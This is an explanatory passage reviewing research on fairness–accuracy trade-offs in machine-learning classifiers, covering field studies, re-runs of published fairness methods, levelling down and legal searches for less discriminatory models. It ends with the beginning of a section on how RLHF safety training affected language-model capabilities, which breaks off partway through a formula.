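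The most accurate cutoffs are 2 for A and 2.5 for B. They reject 2.3% of the people in A who would succeed and 6.7% of those in B. Lowering B's cutoff to 2 equalises these rates but reduces accuracy in B from 93.3% to 90.9%. On an ideal exam where B's unsuccessful members also averaged 0, the most accurate cutoff for B would be 2. It would give 97.7% accuracy and also satisfy equal opportunity.

Dutta and colleagues proved that an ideal distribution of this kind always exists in their setting. The theorem is weak evidence that the conflict comes from bias, because they construct the ideal distribution from the observed distributions alone. One would therefore exist even if the exam measured both groups correctly and the groups really differed. They also noted that the ideal distribution is not unique without further assumptions.

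Their result on collecting more features has more practical use. They measured how well the features separate a group's successes from its failures by the Chernoff information,

$$C(P_0,P_1)=-\min_{0<u<1}\log\sum_x P_0(x)^{1-u}P_1(x)^u$$

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the features among people who fail and people who succeed. A larger value generally allows a lower error rate. In the example it is 2 for A and 1.125 for B. Dutta and colleagues proved that a new feature raises a group's value exactly when it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack.

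Suppose B's members take a second test. Those who would fail score 1 on average and those who would succeed score 2, again with a standard deviation of 1. B's Chernoff information rises to 1.25, and its best achievable accuracy rises to 94.3%. A rule that rejects only 2.3% of B's members who would succeed is 92.7% accurate, so equal opportunity lowers accuracy in B by 1.6 points instead of 2.4.

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) objected that collecting more data about a disadvantaged group can mean more surveillance of people whom the authorities already watch closely. Dutta and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that applicants for jobs or loans often want to provide more information and that an institution can collect the new feature from every group. Cooper and Abrams also criticised Dutta and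 colleagues for treating recorded labels as true while accepting that the data reflect past discrimination.

### Adjusting the data with a causal model

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, tried to construct fair data instead of only proving that such data exist. They imagined a world in which race has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features such as debt. To approximate it, they drew a diagram of which features affect which others, then changed every feature that race affects. For example, if a Black applicant's debt is at the 30th percentile among Black applicants, one of their two methods replaces it with the debt at the 30th percentile among white applicants. Both methods also adjust the outcomes.

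They applied these methods to 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of the white applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants. A model trained and tested on the original data had a demographic parity gap of 19 percentage points. On the adjusted data, the gap was about 1 point, and the differences in false-positive rates, false-negative rates and predictive values were at most 2.5 points. The models ranked applicants almost equally well. The chance that a model scored a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one was 71.6% on the original data and 71.2% or 71.3% on the adjusted data.

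These results do not show that a bank could satisfy demographic parity and still predict repayment equally well. The outcome in the data is approval, not repayment, and Leininger and colleagues tested the fair models on outcomes they had adjusted themselves. The adjustment removes the link between race and outcome, whatever its cause. They state that they treated every such link as unjust and that their methods require a correct causal diagram.

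### When the records cannot reveal the truth

Cooper and Abrams argue that researchers have tacitly accepted that fairness and accuracy conflict. They point out that if lenders wrongly marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model trained on those labels scores well on accuracy by repeating the injustice. Trading fairness against accuracy measured this way puts "fairness in trade-off with unfairness".

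This criticism applies to studies that treat biased records as the truth, but it does not refute the base-rate theorems, which hold even when every label is correct. The claim that there is no conflict also needs evidence that the records often cannot provide. In the hiring example, they show 100 successes among A's 200 members and 50 among B's. If managers mislabelled half of B's successes, requiring equal opportunity raises true accuracy from 65% to 80%. But if the managers rated everyone correctly, B's members succeeded half as often as A's, and the same requirement lowers true accuracy from 77.5% to 72.5%. The records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which is true.

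Data can sometimes show that label errors alone do not explain a difference between two groups. Favier and colleagues give an invented data set in which 71% of men and 27% of women have a positive label. No man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label, while every man with a doctorate does. If label errors depend only on a person's sex and true outcome, the men's labels must contain no errors, so their true rate is 71%. The pattern in the women's labels limits their true rate to between 27% and 41%, so the two true rates cannot be equal.

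But the same data also fit a different idea of a fair world, in which men and women with the same degree are equally likely to succeed. At every level of education, women receive positive labels at two thirds the rate of men, as would happen if a third of the successful women were mislabelled. In a second invented data set, the true base rate shared by men and women could be anything from 33% to 67%. Favier and colleagues conclude that choosing the right thresholds requires prior information or assumptions.

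Cooper and Abrams recommend that researchers state such assumptions and check whether their conclusions hold under different ones. They acknowledge that any model of past unfairness would add new assumptions. Evidence from outside the records can help. For example, Blum and Stangl cite research finding that, for some crimes, police arrest one group far more often than others even though the groups offend at similar rates.

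### Health costs used in place of health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared a biased label, the cost of a patient's care, with a better one, the patient's health. It examined a widely used commercial algorithm that helps American health systems decide which patients should receive extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Because Black patients have less access to care, health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted, and they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

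Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could detect the error because they had data on signs of uncontrolled illness as well as on costs. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. The new version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, though Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the reduction as 84%.

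The improvement came from changing what the algorithm predicted, without requiring equal selection rates. Favier and colleagues point out that demographic parity alone would not have been enough, because a correction also has to reach the right patients. An algorithm that still ranked people by cost could have selected more Black patients but missed the sickest of them.

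## Field studies that found little or no cost of fairness

Like the health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, many public programmes can help only some of the people who need them, so they rank people by predicted risk and serve as many from the top of the list as their resources allow. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how much accuracy four such programmes would lose by making their predictions fairer. Three came from the researchers' own projects with government agencies. The fourth was a hypothetical programme to help teachers whose appeals on the fundraising site DonorsChoose are likely to fail.

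| Setting | Predicted outcome | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Booked into jail within a year | 12% | 500 | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students, El Salvador | Does not return to school next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students too old for their grade and others |
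| Help with fundraising appeals | Not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | Poorer schools and others |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision (also called predictive value), the share of the chosen people who turn out to have the outcome. When the number of places is fixed, the list with the highest precision also has the fewest errors overall. They measured fairness by recall (also called the true-positive rate), the share of the people who will have the outcome that the programme reaches. They required recall to be equal across groups, a standard called equal opportunity, because a programme that offers help does most harm by overlooking people who need it.

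Their method sets a different threshold for each group:

1. Train a model on past records and use it to score a later set of people whose outcomes are already known.
2. Work out how many places each group needs for recall to be equal, keeping the total fixed.
3. Retrain the model on newer records, give each group that number of places among the next set of people, and measure precision and recall there.

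The last step guards against thresholds that look fair only on the data used to choose them.

In Kansas, the researchers first adjusted every model they had trained and tested the results on a single later year. Precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points. They then repeated the test on 5 to 10 successive sets of people or cases in each of the four settings. The unadjusted models all had large disparities, ranging from 50% higher recall for white people in Kansas to as much as 250% among students in El Salvador. The new thresholds greatly reduced these disparities and never changed precision by more than one percentage point. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. A test on so few sets could miss a small loss, but one percentage point of precision in a programme with 500 places is only five people.

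Rodolfa and colleagues compared three ethnic groups in Kansas and found that the best unadjusted models had 40% to 100% higher recall for white people than for Black people. Adjusting the thresholds made recall nearly equal for these two groups. It also helped Hispanic people, though less consistently, perhaps because they were only about 11% of the population. Precision stayed the same when the researchers varied the number of places.

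*Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from an earlier project. The team built a model for the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, which could prepare social-service plans for about 150 people at risk of returning to the criminal justice system. Equalising recall lowered the model's accuracy only very modestly.

### Swapping people with similar scores

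An invented example shows why the loss can be so small. Suppose a programme has 500 places. In group A, 1,000 people will be jailed within a year, and in group B, 500 will. Under a single ranking of both groups, 360 places go to A and 140 to B. The programme then reaches 200 of the 1,000 people in A who will be jailed (20%) and 72 of the 500 in B (14.4%).

The last 40 people chosen from A each have a 50% chance of being jailed, and the next 40 in line from B each have a 45% chance. If the programme gives those 40 places to B, it loses 20 correct choices and gains 18. Recall is then 18% in both groups, and precision falls only from 54.4% to 54%.

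The swap would lower precision more if the model were bad at finding high-risk people in B. If the next people in line had only a 20% chance of being jailed, the programme would have to move about 62 places to equalise recall, and precision would fall by almost 4 points.

Rodolfa and colleagues proposed a similar explanation but did not fully test it. They suggested that when a programme has few places, the cut-off is high, and many people on both sides of it will have the outcome. They expected larger losses in programmes with many more places, and in those where the records predict the outcome much better for one group than for another.

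The choice of method also matters. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) tested other methods in the same four settings. One was to train many models and choose a fairer one, without adjusting thresholds. For the fundraising appeals, this removed the disparity but lost nearly half the precision. In Kansas, it lost a lot of precision and still left recall 27% higher for one group. Another method added a fairness constraint during training, which barely helped in three settings and made the fourth worse. The constraint equalised error rates at the model's usual cut-off, but the programmes used a much higher one.

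Group thresholds removed most of the disparities at negligible cost, so nearly all the precision lost by choosing among models was method cost.

Equalizing recall can make another measure less equal. In the example, before the swap, 55.6% of the people chosen from A and 51.4% of those chosen from B would be jailed. After the swap, the figures are 56.3% and 50%, so the gap in predictive value grows from about 4 points to about 6. In experiments on four standard data sets, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise found that existing fairness methods shift unfairness from one measure to another, while better accuracy reduces total unfairness.

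### Property tax assessments

American counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value, an official estimate of what each home would sell for. Assessors often know little about a home, so their estimates tend towards the local average. They therefore overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. This makes the tax regressive, because owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value.

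Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied this problem with records of 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, covering about 95% of US counties. They measured accuracy by the average percentage difference between assessed value and sale price. Their main fairness measure, the price-related differential, divides the average ratio of assessed value to sale price by the ratio of average assessed value to average sale price. If a home sold for $100,000 is assessed at $120,000, and one sold for $400,000 is assessed at $360,000, the individual ratios are 1.2 and 0.9, which average 1.05. The ratio of the averages is 0.96, so the differential is about 1.09, above the maximum of 1.03 that professional standards allow.

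They ran two experiments, training a separate model for each county and testing it on the most recent year of sales. The first compared a linear model that used three features of each home, such as its size and age, with one that used every available feature. The second used random forests, which combine many decision trees. It started from the county's existing assessments and added census data about the neighbourhood, including income and education but not race.

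| Information added | Counties tested | Counties where accuracy and fairness both changed significantly | Both improved | One improved and the other got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features of the home | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

In most counties, the added information did not significantly change both measures, so the near-perfect agreement describes only the counties where it did.

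The two goals agree so often partly because of how this field defines fairness. Smith and colleagues also measured regressivity by a slope, β, which shows how the logarithm of the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes with the logarithm of the sale price, s. It is zero for a proportional tax and negative for a regressive one. For two models, 1 and 2, with the same average prediction,

$$2\,\mathrm{Var}(s)\,(\beta_2-\beta_1)=(\mathrm{MSE}_1-\mathrm{MSE}_2)+(V_2-V_1)$$

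where MSE is the mean squared error of a model's predictions of s and V is their variance. If model 2 is more accurate, it is also fairer unless its predictions are much more tightly bunched. New information usually spreads predictions out, because the model can better tell unusual homes from average ones.

However, accuracy does not guarantee fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct errors, but mostly for expensive homes, so they can make assessments both more accurate and more regressive.

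Smith and colleagues changed the task by adding information, so their experiments also do not measure how much accuracy a model would lose if it were made fairer without new information. Suppose a model makes the best possible predictions from its data and explains 80% of the variance in s. A county could bring β to zero by stretching the predictions away from the average, but this would raise the mean squared error by 25%.

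Smith and colleagues attribute their result to the nature of property assessment. A perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair by their measures, whereas demographic parity forces errors when base rates differ. Current assessments also leave much room for improvement. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models. Smith and colleagues warn that trade-offs may be more common in offices already close to the best achievable combination of accuracy and fairness.

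### When more data or more features help

Collecting more information will not always make a model fairer. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, showed how to tell what kind is needed by splitting the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts:

$$\text{gap}=\big|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\big|$$

Noise is the error that even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes with the recorded features. Statistical bias arises when a type of model suits a group poorly, for example because it is too simple. Variance comes from the chance makeup of a limited training sample. A more flexible model can reduce bias, more training examples can reduce variance, and only new features can reduce noise. If the groups differ in noise, equalising their error rates requires either new features or added bias or variance that the best classifier would not have.

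Chen and colleagues used the Adult census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates shrank by 40%, and the error rates also fell. A developer who had imposed a fairness constraint when training on the smaller data set might have given up accuracy to fix a gap that more data would have reduced.

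With the largest training set, the false-negative rate was 38.8% for men and 44.8% for women, and the false-positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women. Chen and colleagues extrapolated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 points in false negatives and 8 points in false positives. The false-positive gap was already about 8 points, so more examples of the same kind would hardly change it.

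To find out which features might help, Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of the women who earned more than $50,000 but only 15.7% of the men. More detailed job categories might reduce that difference. In a hospital data set, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Data from more patients would probably not have helped, so they recommended adding features such as laboratory results.

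### Studies that do find a cost

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, found that increasing fairness usually lowered accuracy on four standard data sets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit (loan applicants) and MEPS (a survey used to predict which Americans will make at least ten medical visits in a year). They trained a small neural network to reduce prediction error while increasing a fairness score, and gradually gave fairness more weight. The score was a ratio between groups, where 1 meant parity. Accuracy fell more when the ordinary network started further from parity.

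On MEPS, the ordinary network was about 86.6% accurate, and its ratios lay between 0.50 and 0.71, depending on the measure.

| Quantity compared between groups on MEPS | Ratio reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for everyone | 0.96 | 84.6% |
| Average prediction for people who did make ten or more visits | 0.98 | 86.0% |
| Predictions for such people, in pairs with similar health | 0.91 | 82.3% |

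The first measure resembles demographic parity and the second equal opportunity. Rahman and colleagues considered only settings that lost at most 5 points of accuracy on validation data, so the table does not show how much accuracy would be lost under exact parity. Their COMPAS results are hard to interpret because their ordinary network was 96.6% accurate, whereas an ordinary model in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reached 68.1%. The features that Rahman and colleagues used may have partly revealed the outcome.

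The combination of fairness measure and base rates helps explain why these results look worse than those from the field. In the Adult records, about 30% of men and 10% of women earn more than $50,000, so demographic parity, which requires predicting high earnings at the same rate for both groups, forces some errors. Equal recall and proportional assessments can be met without any errors.

How much accuracy is lost also depends on how strict the fairness requirement is. In the COMPAS experiment with the 68.1% baseline, a mild fairness penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, but it left a 13-point gap in true-positive rates, down from 24. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) imposed four requirements at once, each within 5 points, and even an idealised "oracle" method lost accuracy on both data sets tested, including COMPAS.

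Small samples make results less reliable. German Credit has only 1,000 records, and Rahman and colleagues found that accuracy on it rose and fell erratically. If a fifth of the records were set aside for testing, each person in the test set would account for half a percentage point of accuracy. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) suggests that the small size of COMPAS, with 6,172 records, may also make fairness harder to achieve there. But sample size cannot be the whole explanation, since the San Jose study had only 4,593 properties and found no appreciable loss.

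The loss of accuracy can depend on the model, even on the same data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied fairness constraints to three trained models on the FairGround data set. All three closed 96% to 97% of the gap in positive prediction rates. Two lost about 15 points of accuracy, while the third, a random forest, lost 1. Unless the random forest was much less accurate to begin with, most of the others' loss came from the method rather than the fairness requirement.

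### Whether the results carry over

The field studies refute the claim that a fairer model is always noticeably less accurate. They do not show the typical cost across all uses of machine learning, because the settings were not a random sample. All four policy settings involved offering help to a limited number of people. Lamba and colleagues report that this was the most common kind of problem in their more than 100 projects with governments and charities, so the results are useful evidence for similar programmes.

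These field studies are much weaker evidence for decisions about punishment, where false positives matter more. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also fixed the number of people selected, but estimated a 7% increase in violent crime under equal false-positive rates. Rodolfa and colleagues left open whether fairness would reduce accuracy more if a programme had to satisfy several measures at once, or equalise recall by both race and sex.

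An organisation can use past records to estimate how much precision its own programme would lose by moving places from one group to another. It needs to compare how often the outcome occurred among the last people chosen from the first group and the next people in line from the second. If those rates are close, moving places will reduce precision only slightly.

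## Re-running published fairness methods against a simple baseline

The simplest way to make a classifier fairer is to give each group its own threshold, as Rodolfa and colleagues did. Hardt and colleagues proposed this for equalized odds in 2016. Researchers call it postprocessing, because it changes only how a finished model's scores become decisions. Hundreds of later papers reported better results, usually from altering the training data or procedure. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether these improvements were real.

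### Eleven thousand models

The experiments used six data sets. Five came from the American Community Survey, a census survey, and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The tasks on these were to predict income, health insurance coverage, commuting time, employment and whether someone had moved house. The sixth was MEPS, a survey of medical visits, with about 49,000 records.

They trained four common types of model, alone and combined with five published fairness methods, which made 20 combinations. They trained each one 50 times with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 models per data set. They then repeated the census experiments with two racial groups instead of four, which brought the total to 11,000 models.

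For each task, Cruz and Hardt picked the most accurate model, regardless of how fair it was. They then calculated the best group thresholds for each permitted gap between groups, from zero upwards in steps of one percentage point. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in true-positive or false-positive rates. In all 11 experiments, this model matched or beat every other model at every gap, within statistical error. Finding the thresholds added little to the training time, whereas one of the two strongest competing methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

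A 2016 theorem by Hardt and colleagues helps explain the result. It shows that if a model's scores are close to Bayes-optimal, applying group thresholds to them gives a classifier close to the best possible under equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt think that gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, probably produces close to Bayes-optimal scores on data like these. Other researchers have constructed tasks where group thresholds do badly, but Cruz and Hardt found no real example of this among the 11,000 models.

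Group thresholds still lose accuracy as the permitted gap shrinks. But if the scores are nearly optimal, most of that loss is intrinsic. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found on the COMPAS and Adult data.

### Unprocessing

Earlier papers had found that more complicated methods beat group thresholds. Cruz and Hardt traced this finding to two faults in the comparisons. Suppose, for example, that a paper presents a new method and compares it with group thresholds on an ordinary model.

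| Model | Gap between groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New method, as published | 5 points | 80% |
| Ordinary model, thresholds set for exact equality | 0 points | 77% |
| Ordinary model, thresholds set for a 5-point gap | 5 points | 79% |
| Ordinary model, no fairness requirement | 20 points | 82% |
| New method, unprocessed | 22 points | 83% |
| New method, unprocessed, then thresholds set for a 5-point gap | 5 points | 80% |

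The paper would compare the first two rows and report an advantage of 3 points. Two of those points come from comparing a model that is only roughly fair with one that is exactly fair. Most fairness methods leave some gap between groups, but researchers usually set group thresholds for exact equality, because a simple algorithm existed for that case and popular software didn't support approximate equality. Exact equality also reduces accuracy by an unusually large amount. It can force a classifier to make some decisions at random in every group but one. Cruz and Hardt show an example in which allowing a gap of 5 points removes the need for random decisions, and they released a program that finds the best thresholds for any allowed gap.

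The remaining percentage point comes from the underlying model. The new method produces better scores than the ordinary model, for reasons unrelated to how it achieves fairness. Cruz and Hardt invented unprocessing to detect such differences by removing the fairness constraint. They keep the scores of a model trained to be fair and choose the threshold in each group that gives the highest accuracy, with no fairness requirement. In the example, the new method's scores allow 83% accuracy, compared with 82% for the ordinary model's. Group thresholds applied to the better scores do as well as the new method.

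This happened with the real data too. On three of the five census tasks with four racial groups, the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods may produce more accurate models simply because they use much more computation.

A published frontier can therefore reflect the strength of the base model as well as the accuracy lost to fairness, much as the accuracy gap of a robust image classifier depends on the chosen baseline. The choice of groups also matters. The most accurate model for predicting income had a fairness gap of 38 points with four racial groups, but 16 points with only the two largest. On two other tasks, the gap with two groups was below 1 point, so a benchmark built on them would make almost any method seem to achieve fairness without losing accuracy.

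### Photographs and a single adjustable model

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, meaning records with a fixed list of features. Models for images or text may be further from Bayes-optimal, in which case the theorem's guarantee is weaker. On MEPS, the smallest data set, the results varied so much that a modest advantage for another method could have gone unnoticed.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, tried to improve on plain group thresholds by training the model for use with them. They train only one model, then move the thresholds to produce the whole curve from most accurate to most fair. They use demographic parity as the fairness requirement.

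They start from the fairest classifier and ask how much accuracy returns as the fairness requirement loosens. Correcting the decision about a person whose probability of a positive outcome is η adds |2η − 1| to the expected number of correct decisions, so, as in Menon and Williamson's analysis, decisions about people with η close to 0.5 matter least. Loosening the requirement therefore recovers the most accuracy when many people have probabilities close to the fairest threshold, which is the threshold furthest from 0.5. The training procedure pushes scores towards that threshold while also penalising wrong predictions.

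Sakata and Fukuchi summarised each curve by its hypervolume, the area of the accuracy–fairness chart that a method's results cover. A larger hypervolume is better. CelebA and UTKFace are collections of face photographs.

| Data | Group thresholds on an ordinary model | Sakata and Fukuchi's method | Better of two methods retrained for each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
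| UTKFace | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

The new method's clearest gain over plain thresholds was on CelebA. Its gains on Adult and COMPAS were no larger than the variation between runs. This fits the idea that plain thresholds are harder to beat on tabular data than on photographs. But the method also changes the underlying scores, so this comparison, like those in the earlier studies, cannot separate the quality of the scores from the efficiency of the trade-off. The method handles only two groups and two outcomes and does not yet cover equalized odds.

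### Levelling down

A small gap and high overall accuracy can hide what happens to each group. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, where networks predict attributes such as whether a person wears glasses. The methods narrowed the gap between men and women on the usual measures by lowering accuracy for both groups, and more for the group that had been better off. Philosophers and lawyers call it levelling down when equality comes from making the better-off worse off.

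This happens because large networks can fit their training photographs almost perfectly. Both groups then have an error rate near zero on them, so the network already meets a fairness requirement on the training set. Nearly all of the gap on new photographs is what Chen and colleagues called variance, which a constraint on the training set can't measure. But anything that damages a network can make it look fairer, because a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates in every group.

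Zietlow and colleagues instead generated synthetic faces to make the training data more varied, adding most for whichever group the model did worst on in held-out photographs. They grouped people by sex in one experiment, and by both sex and whether the photograph showed the attribute in another. The figures are averages over 32 attributes.

| Experiment | Training | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst-off group | Gap in true-positive rates |
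|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 photographs | Ordinary | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| Two groups, 10,000 photographs | With synthetic faces | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| Four groups, 160,000 photographs | Ordinary | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| Four groups, 160,000 photographs | With synthetic faces | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

With two groups, accuracy rose slightly both overall and in the worse-off group, yet the standard fairness measure got worse. With four groups, there was a real trade-off: the worst-off group gained 6.3 points, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error rate in the worst-off group instead of by the gap between groups.

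Group thresholds can level down too, even when they work as intended. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose it finds 60% of cases among Black patients and 80% among white patients. Flagging more Black patients with borderline scores might raise their figure to 70%, but would also cause some false alarms. The hospital could then close the remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients, until it finds only 70% of their cases too. This second step would leave more white patients' cancers undetected without helping any Black patients.

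An algorithm that maximises accuracy while requiring equal recall tends to produce this result, because it changes the least certain predictions in both groups. Raising Black patients' recall to 80% would mean changing predictions that are more certain, which would lower accuracy further. The method with the smallest measured loss of accuracy can therefore be worse for patients. This objection is weaker for programmes with a fixed number of places, such as those Rodolfa and colleagues studied, because a place taken from one group goes to someone in the other.

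Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group did worse. Standard reports give only the size of the gap, so a developer would not see this. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead, such as requiring a system to find at least 75% of cancers in every group. They accept that such levelling down is sometimes justified, for instance when it removes an unfair advantage in competition for something scarce, but argue that this is rare in machine learning.

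### Equally accurate models with different effects

Group thresholds also require the developer to know each person's group when making the decision, and using that knowledge may be illegal. American law on employment, lending and housing distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment includes explicitly considering a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule harms one group more without sufficient justification. A lender that sets different thresholds for Black and white applicants risks a claim of disparate treatment.

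Another option is to choose among models that don't use group membership. Many models can be equally accurate, because the same number of errors can fall on different people. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 in each group would repay. One model wrongly approves 20 people in group A and wrongly rejects 20 in group B, so it is 80% accurate and approves 70 people from A and 30 from B. A second model makes 10 errors of each kind in each group, so it is also 80% accurate but approves 50 people from each.

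Developers routinely come across such alternatives, because changing the random seed, list of features or training sample yields a slightly different model. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies should have to look for them. Under the law as they describe it, a company that has justified a model with a disparate impact can still lose if the plaintiff points to an alternative that serves the same purpose with less harm. Plaintiffs rarely have the data or skills to find one, while developers already compare many models for accuracy and could easily compare disparities too. Black and colleagues maintain that such a search differs from the race-conscious college admissions that the US Supreme Court has struck down, because no decision about an individual depends on race.

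The main example is Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning and agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's input features, adjusted the training settings, and found several models with smaller disparities. Their performance was within the statistical uncertainty of the original model's score, so the monitor counted them as performing equally well. Upstart declined the recommended approach, saying it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The two sides could not agree on how to decide whether two models perform equally well, so the case ended without establishing whether the fairer models performed worse.

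### How far a search can go

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when a trade-off with demographic parity becomes unavoidable. They measured a model's usefulness by its true-positive rate minus λ times its false-positive rate, where λ is the weight of a false positive. A classifier that is at least as useful and selects both groups equally often exists whenever the original model's usefulness is no higher than

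$$U^*=1-\min\!\left(\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right)(p_1-p_2)$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome, and p₁ and p₂ are the base rates, where p₁ is the higher one. For the bank in the earlier example, with base rates of 60% and 40%, setting λ = 1 gives a limit of 0.8, which corresponds to the same 90% accuracy as before. If a bank's model is only 75% accurate, the difference in base rates alone doesn't show that making the model fair must make it less accurate.

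But constructing the alternative model in the proof requires knowing who will repay, which no bank can know in advance. Laufer and colleagues warn that although such a model exists, it may not be available or easy to find. The same caution applies to the claim by Black and colleagues that a less discriminatory model almost always exists. If a model is already close to Bayes-optimal for the recorded features, equally accurate alternatives can differ from it only on borderline cases.

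Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But getting very close to it is feasible, at least for someone with full knowledge of the population.

They then tried a simple search on the Adult data. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the training data, chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of people, and tested it on a third. The chosen version's gap was smaller than the average version's by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1.0 for random forests. Usefulness rose slightly for random forests, fell significantly for logistic regression, and did not change significantly for decision trees. On German Credit, which has few records and had little initial disparity, no reduction was significant.

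Such a search can find small improvements, sometimes without losing accuracy, but setting a separate threshold for each group can remove the whole gap. The search also does not reliably pick the best candidate. For random forests on resampled data, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new people only 37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing firms for rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory.

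A firm also needs to know when it may stop searching for a less discriminatory algorithm. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for calculating, after each round of retraining, a limit that further rounds are unlikely to exceed. The firm could use this limit to show a court that continuing would probably gain little. The limit covers only continued retraining, so a different method or better records might still do more. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides a statistical test of whether any less discriminatory alternative exists, given the limited data available to regulators.

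## What safety training has cost language models

The measured loss of capability in a language model depends on the baseline and the training method, as does the measured loss of accuracy in a fair classifier. Language models are first trained to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, which is called pretraining. Later training to make them helpful and safe can damage the skills they learned in pretraining.

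### InstructGPT

The company OpenAI reported an early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model that merely continued whatever text it received. They turned it into InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
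3. The language model practised answering requests, and training adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and HellaSwag, in which the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

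Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing pretraining text into the third step. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb E[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\text{pretraining text}}[\log \pi(x)]$$

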